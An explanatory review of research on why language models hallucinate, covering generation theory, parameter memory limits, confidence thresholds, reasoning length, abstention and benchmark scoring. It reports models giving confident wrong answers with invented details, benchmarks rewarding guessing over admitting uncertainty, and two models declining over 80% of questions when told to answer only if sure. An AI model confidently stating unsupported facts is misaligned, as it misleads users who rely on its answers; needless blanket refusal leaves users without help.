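Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm keep making errors forever and study the long-run share of steps on which it errs. They prove that for every rate above 0% and up to 100%, some collection can be generated at that rate but at no lower one. The collections therefore form a hierarchy, ordered by their minimum hallucination rate.

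At the bottom of the hierarchy, an algorithm may make infinitely many errors and still have an error rate of zero. In one construction, the language follows a path through an infinite branching tree, with one string at the first fork, two at the second, three at the third and so on. Once the adversary reveals one string at a fork, the others there are safe to output. The algorithm has to guess only when a fork runs out of strings, and the adversary can then make the guess wrong by taking the other branch. The first 100 forks hold 5,050 strings, so the algorithm makes at most 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or 2%. After 1,000 forks the rate is at most 0.2%, and this bound keeps falling towards zero.

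The collection at the top contains every infinite set of positive whole numbers. The adversary always reveals a number larger than any that has come up so far, so the algorithm is never right. As in the proof of Theorem 3, the correct answer can stay undecided until after the guess. But no amount of data helps here, whereas more training data reduces the missing mass for a fixed set of birthdays.

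The model also involves a trade-off between variety and accuracy. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm first produces a broad range of strings, some of them wrong, and later gives up breadth to avoid errors. It then behaves rather like the model that always names the same juror. Kleinberg and Wei's *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that an algorithm can avoid errors without losing so much breadth. Their algorithm eventually makes no errors, yet its outputs still make up a positive share of the language. For some larger collections of languages, however, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that breadth can't exceed a certain level, even with no limit on errors.

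The hallucination rate can also mislead when an algorithm repeats itself. An algorithm that outputs one correct string 99 times for every new wrong one errs on only 1% of steps, but nearly all of its distinct outputs are wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study algorithms that may not repeat a string and find the same kind of hierarchy.

### Errors on infinitely many questions

Some researchers have argued from the theory of computation that hallucination is inevitable. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a strong version of this result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but argue that it has little practical importance.

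In the proof, language models are treated as computer programs, and all possible models and all possible questions are numbered. The correct answer to question i is defined as the first string that none of programs 1 to i gives as its answer. Program 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other program is likewise wrong from the question with its own number onward. So there is a set of correct answers for which every program errs on infinitely many questions, however well it is trained.

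The argument would fail if "I don't know" were always acceptable, because the proof gives each question only one acceptable answer.

Even without abstention, errors can be extremely rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A program that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any fixed distribution of questions, a program that memorises enough correct training examples can make the probability of an error as small as you like. They add that some of the examples can be wrong, as long as the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable.

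In the worst case, the program has to see most of the possible strings, and with 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters. No training method can do much better without assuming some pattern in the answers. If the training examples cover at most half of a finite set of questions and there are p possible answers, then any method has an expected error rate of at least ½ × (1 − 1/p) for some assignment of correct answers to the questions. For birthdays, this bound is 49.9%, which is also the expected error rate of a model that memorises half of them and guesses the rest.

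Suzuki and colleagues' positive result is therefore compatible with Theorem 3. Theorem 3 gives a minimum error rate for a given amount of training data, while their result applies as the data grows without limit and the missing mass shrinks towards zero. This shrinkage requires a fixed distribution of questions. If users keep asking about yesterday's lunches, new facts appear as fast as the old ones enter the training text, and the missing mass need not shrink.

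## Why can a model err on facts it was trained on?

Even if the missing mass were zero, a model could still get facts wrong. The memorise-or-guess model behind Theorem 3's upper bound stores every answer in its training data perfectly. A real model has a limited number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the facts need more memory than the parameters provide, the model must get some wrong, however often they appear in the training text.

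### The cost of storing random facts

No rule produces birthdays, so a model has to store each one. There are 365^N possible lists of birthdays for N people, and a memory of b bits has only 2^b possible states. If 2^b is smaller than 365^N, at least two lists leave the memory in the same state, and a model that relies on that memory will be wrong about at least one of them. Storing any list without errors therefore takes N × log2(365) bits, or 8.51 bits per person, which equals the answer entropy. A billion birthdays take 8.5 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes.

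Better model design can't reduce the amount of information needed to store an arbitrary fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year in which an organisation was founded. General knowledge may narrow it to the years from 1500 to 2025, but picking out the right one still takes about 9 bits. Li tested models on up to 1,400 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Between older and newer models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had become more compact as fast as reasoning skills have, the gain would have been about ten times as large.

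### How many bits a parameter holds

To measure a model's capacity, researchers train it on random data of known entropy and calculate how much it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) used biographies of invented people. In the version of their test that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes, each biography gives a date of birth, a city of birth, a university, a major and an employer, which together carry about 47.6 bits. According to Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit after 100 times. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports from the same work that rounding each parameter to 8 bits made almost no difference to capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

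Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for GPT-style models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same method on a different task and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter from random sequences of 100 binary digits. Their estimate may be too high, because they counted a sequence as fully memorised once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly, which requires only about 53 bits of information per sequence.

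This is what each measurement implies for a model that stores a billion birthdays and nothing else:

| Data and training | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random data, GPT-style models | 3.6 | 2.4 billion |
| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 4.3 billion |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 8.5 billion |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 10.9 billion |
| Invented biographies, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 12 billion |
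| Random binary sequences | 0.5 to 1 | 8.5 to 17 billion |

A model with 2 billion parameters that stores 2 bits in each could hold only 4 bits per birthday. Fano's inequality implies that its error rate would then be at least about 41%.

All these estimates assume that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh and colleagues dispute this. They trained small models on between 45 and 49,920 random facts, and found that the width a model needs to memorise them all grows only with the logarithm of their number. But the model's embedding table, which converts words into numbers, also grew with the data, because it has a row for each person or thing. Total capacity also can't grow faster than the number of parameters, because each parameter has a fixed number of digits and so can hold only a fixed number of bits.

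### Why large models still forget

By these estimates, a billion birthdays would take up about 1% or less of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. But the model has to store other information too. Basareh and colleagues cite an estimate, which they consider too high, that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

Training also devotes only part of a model's memory to random facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives two reasons. First, grammar and other common patterns help predict far more text than any one person's birthday does, so a model learns them sooner. Second, developers help a model cope with new text by using techniques such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small, but these also discourage memorisation.

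Models make the most errors on facts that appear rarely in training. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training, and one with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. The larger model probably had enough capacity for every profile, since at 48 bits each, all 400,000 would need only 19 million bits. Its errors therefore seem better explained by the small number of exposures than by limited capacity, which is how Guo and Li explain the results.

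Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models memorise a sequence after fewer exposures, and that memorising one set of random sequences speeds up memorising another. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some new sequences after a single exposure. But learning the new set made the models forget the old one. So a model may get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact, or because later training overwrote it.

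### Separating true claims from false ones

Limited memory explains why a model makes errors, but not why it makes them confidently. A model could forget some facts and assign low confidence to every claim it can't confirm. Guo and Li prove that, under certain conditions, this would be a poor use of memory.

In one formal analysis, a model assigns each claim, such as "Farid was born on 3 July", a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is true. A random set of n claims is true, and many more are false. The training data contains every true claim, and the model can treat all others as false, so the data is enough to classify every claim. The model's memory is defined as the mutual information between the trained model and the set of true claims.

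Theorem 3.1 in Guo and Li's paper gives the minimum memory per fact when false claims vastly outnumber true ones. This minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the confidences of true claims and those of false claims. For each true claim, the relevant ratio is how many times more common its confidence is among true claims than among false ones. The divergence is the average base-2 logarithm of this ratio over all true claims. If every true claim gets a confidence of 95% and one false claim in 20 gets it too, the ratio is 20 and the minimum is log2(20), or about 4.3 bits per fact.

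This figure can be derived from a long numbered list of rules, each of which accepts a random 5% of all claims. The probability that a given rule accepts all n true claims is 0.05^n, so finding one that does takes about 20^n tries on average. Writing down its number takes n × log2(20) bits, or 4.3 bits per fact. This rule accepts every true claim, but it also accepts about 5% of the false ones, because the search tested it only on true claims.

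Suppose a rule must never accept a false claim but may forget some facts. If there are a million claims for each true one, identifying a true claim takes about 20 bits. A memory of 4.3 bits per fact is then enough for only about a fifth of the facts. As the number of false claims grows, that fraction shrinks towards zero, so a rule with limited memory can avoid every false claim only by accepting almost nothing.

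### Why a confidence threshold doesn't remove the errors

You might expect the wrongly accepted claims to get a lower confidence than the true ones, so that a stricter threshold would remove them. Guo and Li's Theorem 4.1 shows that the best use of memory rules this out. It measures errors by log loss, the penalty used in ordinary training, which is −ln(x) for giving a true claim a confidence of x and −ln(1 − x) for giving it to a false one. For a given amount of memory, the loss is lowest when

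- every true claim gets the same high confidence, x*
- a fraction q* of false claims also get exactly x*
- all other false claims get a confidence of zero.

This takes log2(1/q*) bits of memory per fact, where q* is the fraction of false claims that the model misclassifies as facts. Each additional bit halves q*. With 4.3 bits per fact, q* is 5%. If training gives equal weight to true and false claims, the best value of x* is then 1/(1 + 0.05), or 95%.

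If a model gives all the facts and 5% of the false claims the same 95% confidence, no threshold can separate them. A threshold below 95% accepts both groups, and one above 95% rejects everything. To give those false claims slightly lower confidence, the model would need memory to distinguish them from the facts. Using that memory to reduce the confidence of some false claims to zero lowers the loss further.

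Guo and Li tested this with small models trained from scratch to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings, treated as true, from all other 15-letter strings. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters and stored about 2 bits per parameter. The model with one parameter per true string therefore stored about 2 bits per fact, for which the formula gives a q* of 25%. As predicted, the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. The measured divergence was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the models' losses. The prediction was less accurate when training gave true strings little weight, because the confidences for both true and false strings then spread out instead of clustering at two values. Giving true strings more weight raised recall, but the models then accepted many more false ones.

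They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (book identification numbers). They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The divergence was 14–22% above the minimum for both kinds of number, so what the model already knew about ISBNs gave no measurable advantage. In one ISBN run, the divergence was about 3.4 bits per fact, which corresponds to a q* of about 9%.

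These models stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits on another Qwen model, so the lower figures aren't a general limit of LoRA. You therefore can't determine how much a model has stored about a particular set of facts from its parameter count alone.

### Recall, information and false positives

The threshold result applies to models that minimise log loss. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a bound that covers any model and any threshold. Let α be the recall, the fraction of true claims that the model accepts, and β the false-positive rate, the fraction of false claims that it accepts. Let R be the information that the model's confidences carry per fact, in nats. (A nat is 1.44 bits, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.) When true claims are very rare among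 all claims, their Theorem 3.3 says that

**β ≥ e^(−(R + h(α))/α)**

Here h(α) is the biased-coin entropy from Fano's inequality, in nats. With perfect recall, α is 1 and h(α) is zero, so the bound is e^(−R), which equals Guo and Li's 2^(−bits). For R = 3, this bound is about 5%.

| Information per fact | Minimum β at 100% recall | At 90% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat (1.4 bits) | 37% | 23% | 3.4% |
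| 3 nats (4.3 bits) | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) | 0.27% | 0.10% | 0.0002% |

Going by the table, a model could avoid most false positives by giving up half of its facts, but only if it uses all its memory on the other half during training. With 3 nats per fact, this would cut the minimum β from 5% to 0.06%. If a model has already spread its memory over all the facts and given them the same confidence, rejecting half of the accepted claims at random would reduce recall to 50% but lower β only to 2.5%.

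The false-positive rate is the fraction of all false claims that the model accepts as true. It differs from err, the error rate in the earlier theorems, because a single question can have hundreds of false answers. At 3 nats per birthday, a false-positive rate of 5% means that the model can't distinguish about 18 wrong dates per person from the right one, so if it had to name a date, it would be wrong about 95% of the time.

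### Knowing that each person has one birthday

Storing a birthday exactly takes 8.5 bits, or 5.9 nats. Yet at R = 5.9, the bound is still 1/365, so the model accepts about one of the 364 wrong dates for each person.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the assumption that true claims are extremely rare, when in fact one date in 365 is true. Guo and Li's version of the bound for a fixed ratio of true to false claims (Lemma 3.4) gives 0.54 wrong dates per person at 8.5 bits for a large population.

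The rest arises because the claim-checking model treats every set of n claims as possible, including sets that give Farid two birthdays and Ema none. There are many more sets of n claims than lists with exactly one date per person, so identifying the right one takes 9.95 bits per fact instead of 8.51. A model restricted to one birthday per person doesn't need the extra 1.44 bits, because it can store one date for each person and reject the other 364 without storing anything about them.

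| Bits per fact | Wrong dates accepted per person: formula for very rare facts | Exact minimum for any set of claims | Minimum if each person has one birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 18.1 | 17.7 | 17.2 |
| 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 9.95 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint that each person has only one birthday hardly helps a model with little memory, but it removes the errors entirely when the model has enough. With 4.3 bits per birthday, a model can at best narrow each one down to about 18 dates, much like the model with 23-date ranges in the discussion of Fano's inequality.

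Guo and Li's result explains errors about birthdays only when the model can store less than 8.5 bits per person. It is a better guide to questions with an unknown number of true answers, such as which papers a researcher has written. A researcher's name doesn't determine how many papers they have written, so knowing one real title doesn't rule out an invented one.

### Rules and facts share one memory

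So far, the model's memory has held only facts. Xu and colleagues also consider a world with both atomic facts, which can't be derived from other facts, and composite facts, which follow from atomic facts by a rule. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that has learned the rule for grandmothers doesn't need to store this last fact.

Their Lemma 4.1 divides the information that a model holds about its training data into three parts:

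**total information = rules + atomic facts + a record of which facts were in the training data**

The last part is the information a model retains about which true facts were in its training data, beyond its information about the world. It is useless for answering questions. A model that does better on its training examples than on new ones must hold some of this information.

Suppose that the total is at most C nats, that the rules take at least C_rule of them, and that the record of the training data takes at least C_gen. For n₁ atomic facts with perfect recall, and again with true claims very rare, Theorem 4.1 in Xu and colleagues' paper gives

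**β ≥ e^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)**

For example, a model with 3 billion nats of capacity for a billion facts has 3 nats per fact, so its minimum false-positive rate is 5%. If learning rules takes up 1 billion nats, only 2 nats per fact remain and the minimum rises to 13.5%. If a record of the training data takes up another half a billion, 1.5 nats per fact remain and the minimum rises to 22%.

Rules can still be worth the memory they use, because a single rule can replace many stored facts. But a model can't work out a person's birthday from a rule, so it may become better at reasoning and worse at recalling dates if its memory stays the same size. The theorem doesn't cover how training will divide the memory or whether any model can reach the minimum.

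Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in an artificial world of people-like entities and relations between them. They trained models with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters from scratch on facts written as three symbols: an entity, a relation and a second entity. In the main experiments, the training data contained all 24,704 atomic facts and a varying number of composite ones. To measure hallucination, they set the threshold at the lowest probability the model gave to any true fact, so recall was perfect. They then replaced the second entity in each atomic fact with every other entity and counted how many of these false claims reached the threshold.

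One experiment with 4,096 rules varied the share of composite facts in the training data from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest false claims at intermediate shares. The mixture mattered less for larger models. Adding composite facts, which show the rules being applied, therefore didn't reliably help a model recognise atomic facts, even though every atomic fact stayed in the training data.

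Another experiment compared 16, 256 and 6,400 rules, with equal numbers of atomic and composite facts in training. The training data stayed the same size, so only the complexity of the rules changed. At a given model size, more rules led to more false positives, and larger models could handle more rules before false positives increased. With enough parameters, false positives fell to zero.

Both results fit the theory, but the way Xu and colleagues chose the threshold allows another explanation. The threshold depends on the worst-scoring true fact of either kind, including composite facts absent from training. If a model fails to infer just one of these, the threshold drops and more false atomic claims pass it, even if the model has stored the atomic facts as well as before. Such failures are more likely when there are more rules to learn. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much information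 the models held about rules and about facts, and they describe the evidence as qualitative.

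## Can longer reasoning or abstaining lower the hallucination rate?

The amount of information in a model is fixed once training ends, but developers can still change its error rate by having it reason longer or abstain more often. Longer reasoning means writing more intermediate text before the final answer. This can help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, and in some tests it led models to attempt more questions and make more errors. Abstaining can in principle reduce the error rate to zero, but it usually eliminates some correct answers too.

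### Why reasoning can't supply a missing fact

If a model has no information about Farid's birthday, asking it for the date a thousand times, having it check each answer, and taking a majority vote won't help. Zhao and colleagues prove this for all procedures of this kind using the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can't add information about its source.

Their theorem covers any method that sends a series of queries to a fixed model and works out a final response from the replies. Each query may depend on earlier replies, and the method may also use the probabilities that the model gives to particular answers. It may not use an outside source, such as a search engine. The proof follows the information from the correct answer A to the final response R̂:

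1. Training may give the model, p̂, some information about A.
2. The method chooses its first query without access to A, and the reply depends only on the query and the model. The same is true of each later query and reply. The full transcript, T, therefore contains no information about A beyond what is in the model.
3. The method derives R̂ from T, perhaps with some random choices, so R̂ can't carry more information about A than T does.

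For a prompt c, this gives

**I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)**

If Farid's birthday was absent from the training data, the right-hand side is zero, and any date the model names has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, however long the model reasons. If the model has 4 bits of information about each birthday, Fano's inequality limits every method of this kind to at most 59% accuracy.

The error rate also depends on how often the model answers. It equals the answer rate minus the accuracy, so the ceiling on accuracy leads to a minimum error rate:

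**error rate ≥ answer rate − (I + 1)/log2 M**

A model that has 4 bits of information about each birthday and answers 70% of questions must get at least 11% of all questions wrong. For a model with no information, the highest possible accuracy is exactly the answer rate divided by 365. If longer reasoning raises this model's answer rate from 30% to 80%, its error rate rises from 29.9% to 79.8%. The theorem doesn't determine whether longer reasoning will change the answer rate, so that has to be measured.

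### Fourteen models and three sets of questions

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models without access to outside sources. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions reflect what users commonly want to know. FRAMES questions, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, often require combining several facts.

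The researchers varied reasoning length in one of three ways, depending on the model. Some models have an effort setting, and others accept a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For the rest, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning. Most prompts told the model to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions when given this instruction, so the researchers left it out for those two models.

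For most models, longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. But the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 models on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 percentage points as their reasoning budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short.

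Errors often became more common as models reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's error rate rose by more than 15 points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The error rate rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their reasoning grew more than eightfold. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

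Most of these changes came from how often the models answered. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined to answer 95.0% at low effort and had answered only 5% correctly. Grok-3 mini, by contrast, abstained more often with longer reasoning. Of the SimpleQA errors it avoided by reasoning for longer, it avoided 93.1% by abstaining.

Majority voting had a similar effect. With 15 samples instead of one, GPT-5 mini's error rate fell by 8 points, but its accuracy on SimpleQA rose by only about 1 point. Most of the errors that disappeared became abstentions.

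Zhao and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can reinforce an early guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty about the same wrong year, adding invented details. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. This is weaker evidence because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens at high effort than at low effort.

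The experiment is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because nobody measured how much information the models had about the answers. Accuracy could also level off because a model fails to retrieve facts that it has stored. A comparison with no reasoning at all suggests that retrieval matters. These are the results on SimpleQA when the models went from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens:

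| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% |

A little reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy. It also halved GPT-5 mini's error rate, to about 41%, but further reasoning raised the rate back above 55%. Qwen3-8B made far fewer errors but got no more questions right, so all of its improvement came from abstaining.

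### Retrieving facts the model has stored

GPT-5's accuracy doubled even though the information in the model stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues call such questions compute-limited, because the model has enough information to answer them but needs more computation to use it. They call a question information-limited if the model has too little information to answer it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two cases with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question, without reasoning. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored. To count a fact as known, they required the model to answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these reversed the direction of the fact. For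 example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11–12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that weren't stored. This gap is what you would expect if reasoning mainly retrieves information. Reasoning also helped more with obscure facts. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for the least visited Wikipedia pages and 11 points for the most visited.

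These figures don't mean models have stored 95% of all facts. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects and is a common source of training text, so the share would presumably be much lower for private people's birthdays. The passage might also contain hints that help the model infer a fact it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

In one experiment in *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps with simple questions by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the extra computation, regardless of the text's content. More filler improved the results up to about 2,000 tokens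 and then made them worse.

Recalling related facts also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning but the right one after listing the kings in order. However, recalling false facts can make the final answer less accurate. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more mistakes in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

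They also found that reasoning increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in 100 attempts. This measure can overstate what a model has stored, because some guesses are right by chance. Someone guessing birthdays at random, with 100 attempts per person, would name the right date at least once for 24% of people.

Training can improve retrieval too, at least for well-known facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on new questions from the same collection rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, but its accuracy on SimpleQA rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. The data-processing theorem doesn't limit such training, because training changes the model. SimpleQA accuracy may have risen so little because this fairly small model never stored most of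 the obscure facts the benchmark tests.

Reasoning helps more when a question requires several steps. A model may have stored the year of Picasso's death and the release dates of Pink Floyd's albums, but not the answer to a question that links them. On FRAMES, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% without reasoning to 64.9% at low reasoning effort.

If a model can search, the ceiling depends on the combined information in the model and its sources. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, which ask for hard-to-find facts. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut errors from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy didn't change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and errors rose by more than 10 percentage points.

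### When should a model abstain?

If neither the model nor its sources contain a person's birthday, the only reliable way to avoid an error is to abstain. A model that answers only questions whose answers it has memorised is not calibrated, but it makes no errors, so hallucination isn't inevitable.

The decision is harder when a model has partial information. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the model's confidence in its best answer is p, its expected score from answering is

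p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t = L/(1 + L). Solving for L gives the penalty that produces a given threshold:

**L = t/(1 − t)**

Kalai and colleagues point out that you can create the same incentive without a penalty by awarding t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Answering then earns p points on average, so the model should again answer only if p exceeds t.

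Now suppose a model has narrowed Farid's birthday down to 3 July or 4 July, with each equally likely. It has 7.5 of the 8.5 bits needed to identify the date, but its best guess will still be wrong half the time. The table shows the expected score for guessing one of the two dates and for guessing blindly among all 365:

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Guess between two dates | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
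| 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.003 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −8.97 |

The model should name one of the two dates if the threshold is below 0.5 and abstain if it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are equally good. Abstaining is better than blind guessing whenever the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds just 1/364 of a point.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining on any test that marks responses only right or wrong and counts abstentions as wrong. At least one response to each question is correct, so whatever the model's beliefs, some response must have a chance of earning the point, which an abstention cannot earn.

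Even if the model's confidence is accurate, a threshold of t = 0.9 means up to 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong. The rule also needs a good measure of confidence when the model answers. *I-CALM* (2026), which describes a method for encouraging abstention, notes that calibrating such measures remains difficult and that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident. No threshold can separate facts from false claims when the model gives both the same high confidence, as it does with some false claims in Guo and Li's theorem about limited memory.

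Recognising that it doesn't know an answer can nevertheless be easier for a model than knowing the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer, but one that has learned a little must judge how far to trust its answer.

### Scores that reward guessing

Most of the widely used benchmarks have no penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for "I don't know". Under WildBench's instructions, an abstention may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors may get 5 or 6. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so they have a reason to reject a technique that reduces errors if it also lowers accuracy.

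To show this conflict, Kalai and colleagues asked four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They then applied a consistency check in which each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the response became an abstention.

In the first version of the experiment, the prompt contained only the question. In the second, it also stated the scoring rule, such as 50% credit for an abstention. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric. The table shows the results before and after the check. The error rates follow from the published scores, because the score with a penalty of 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

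| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Correct, rule with no penalty | Score, rule with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

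When no rule was stated, the check removed about two thirds of the errors for the first three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered accuracy for all four. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject the check. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score, with or without a penalty.

The improvement without a penalty came from a different procedure. Because the rule was never to abstain, the model picked the better of its two answers when they were inconsistent, instead of abstaining. The conflict disappeared because the same technique could adapt to the stated rule, guessing when guessing was appropriate and abstaining when it wasn't.

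Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The choice of rule changed the accuracy ranking of two smaller models, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. Without a stated rule, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5 mini attempted about another 62% of the questions, but only about 9% of those extra attempts were correct, compared with 43% of its attempts when it was free to decline. It had therefore been declining mostly questions that it would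 have got wrong.

### Objections to changing the scoring

People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so a model could do well under open rubrics, which state the scoring rule, and still guess in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are more realistic, and suggest that these tests could use penalties suited to each question. The tests would then also measure how well a model judges the seriousness of an error. For example, inventing an expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than giving the wrong capacity limit for an elevator. But someone would have to decide how harmful each error is, which is unnecessary with a stated rule.

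Kalai and colleagues argue for changing the main benchmarks rather than just adding separate tests for hallucination. They say such tests already exist and have little effect when hundreds of other benchmarks reward guessing.

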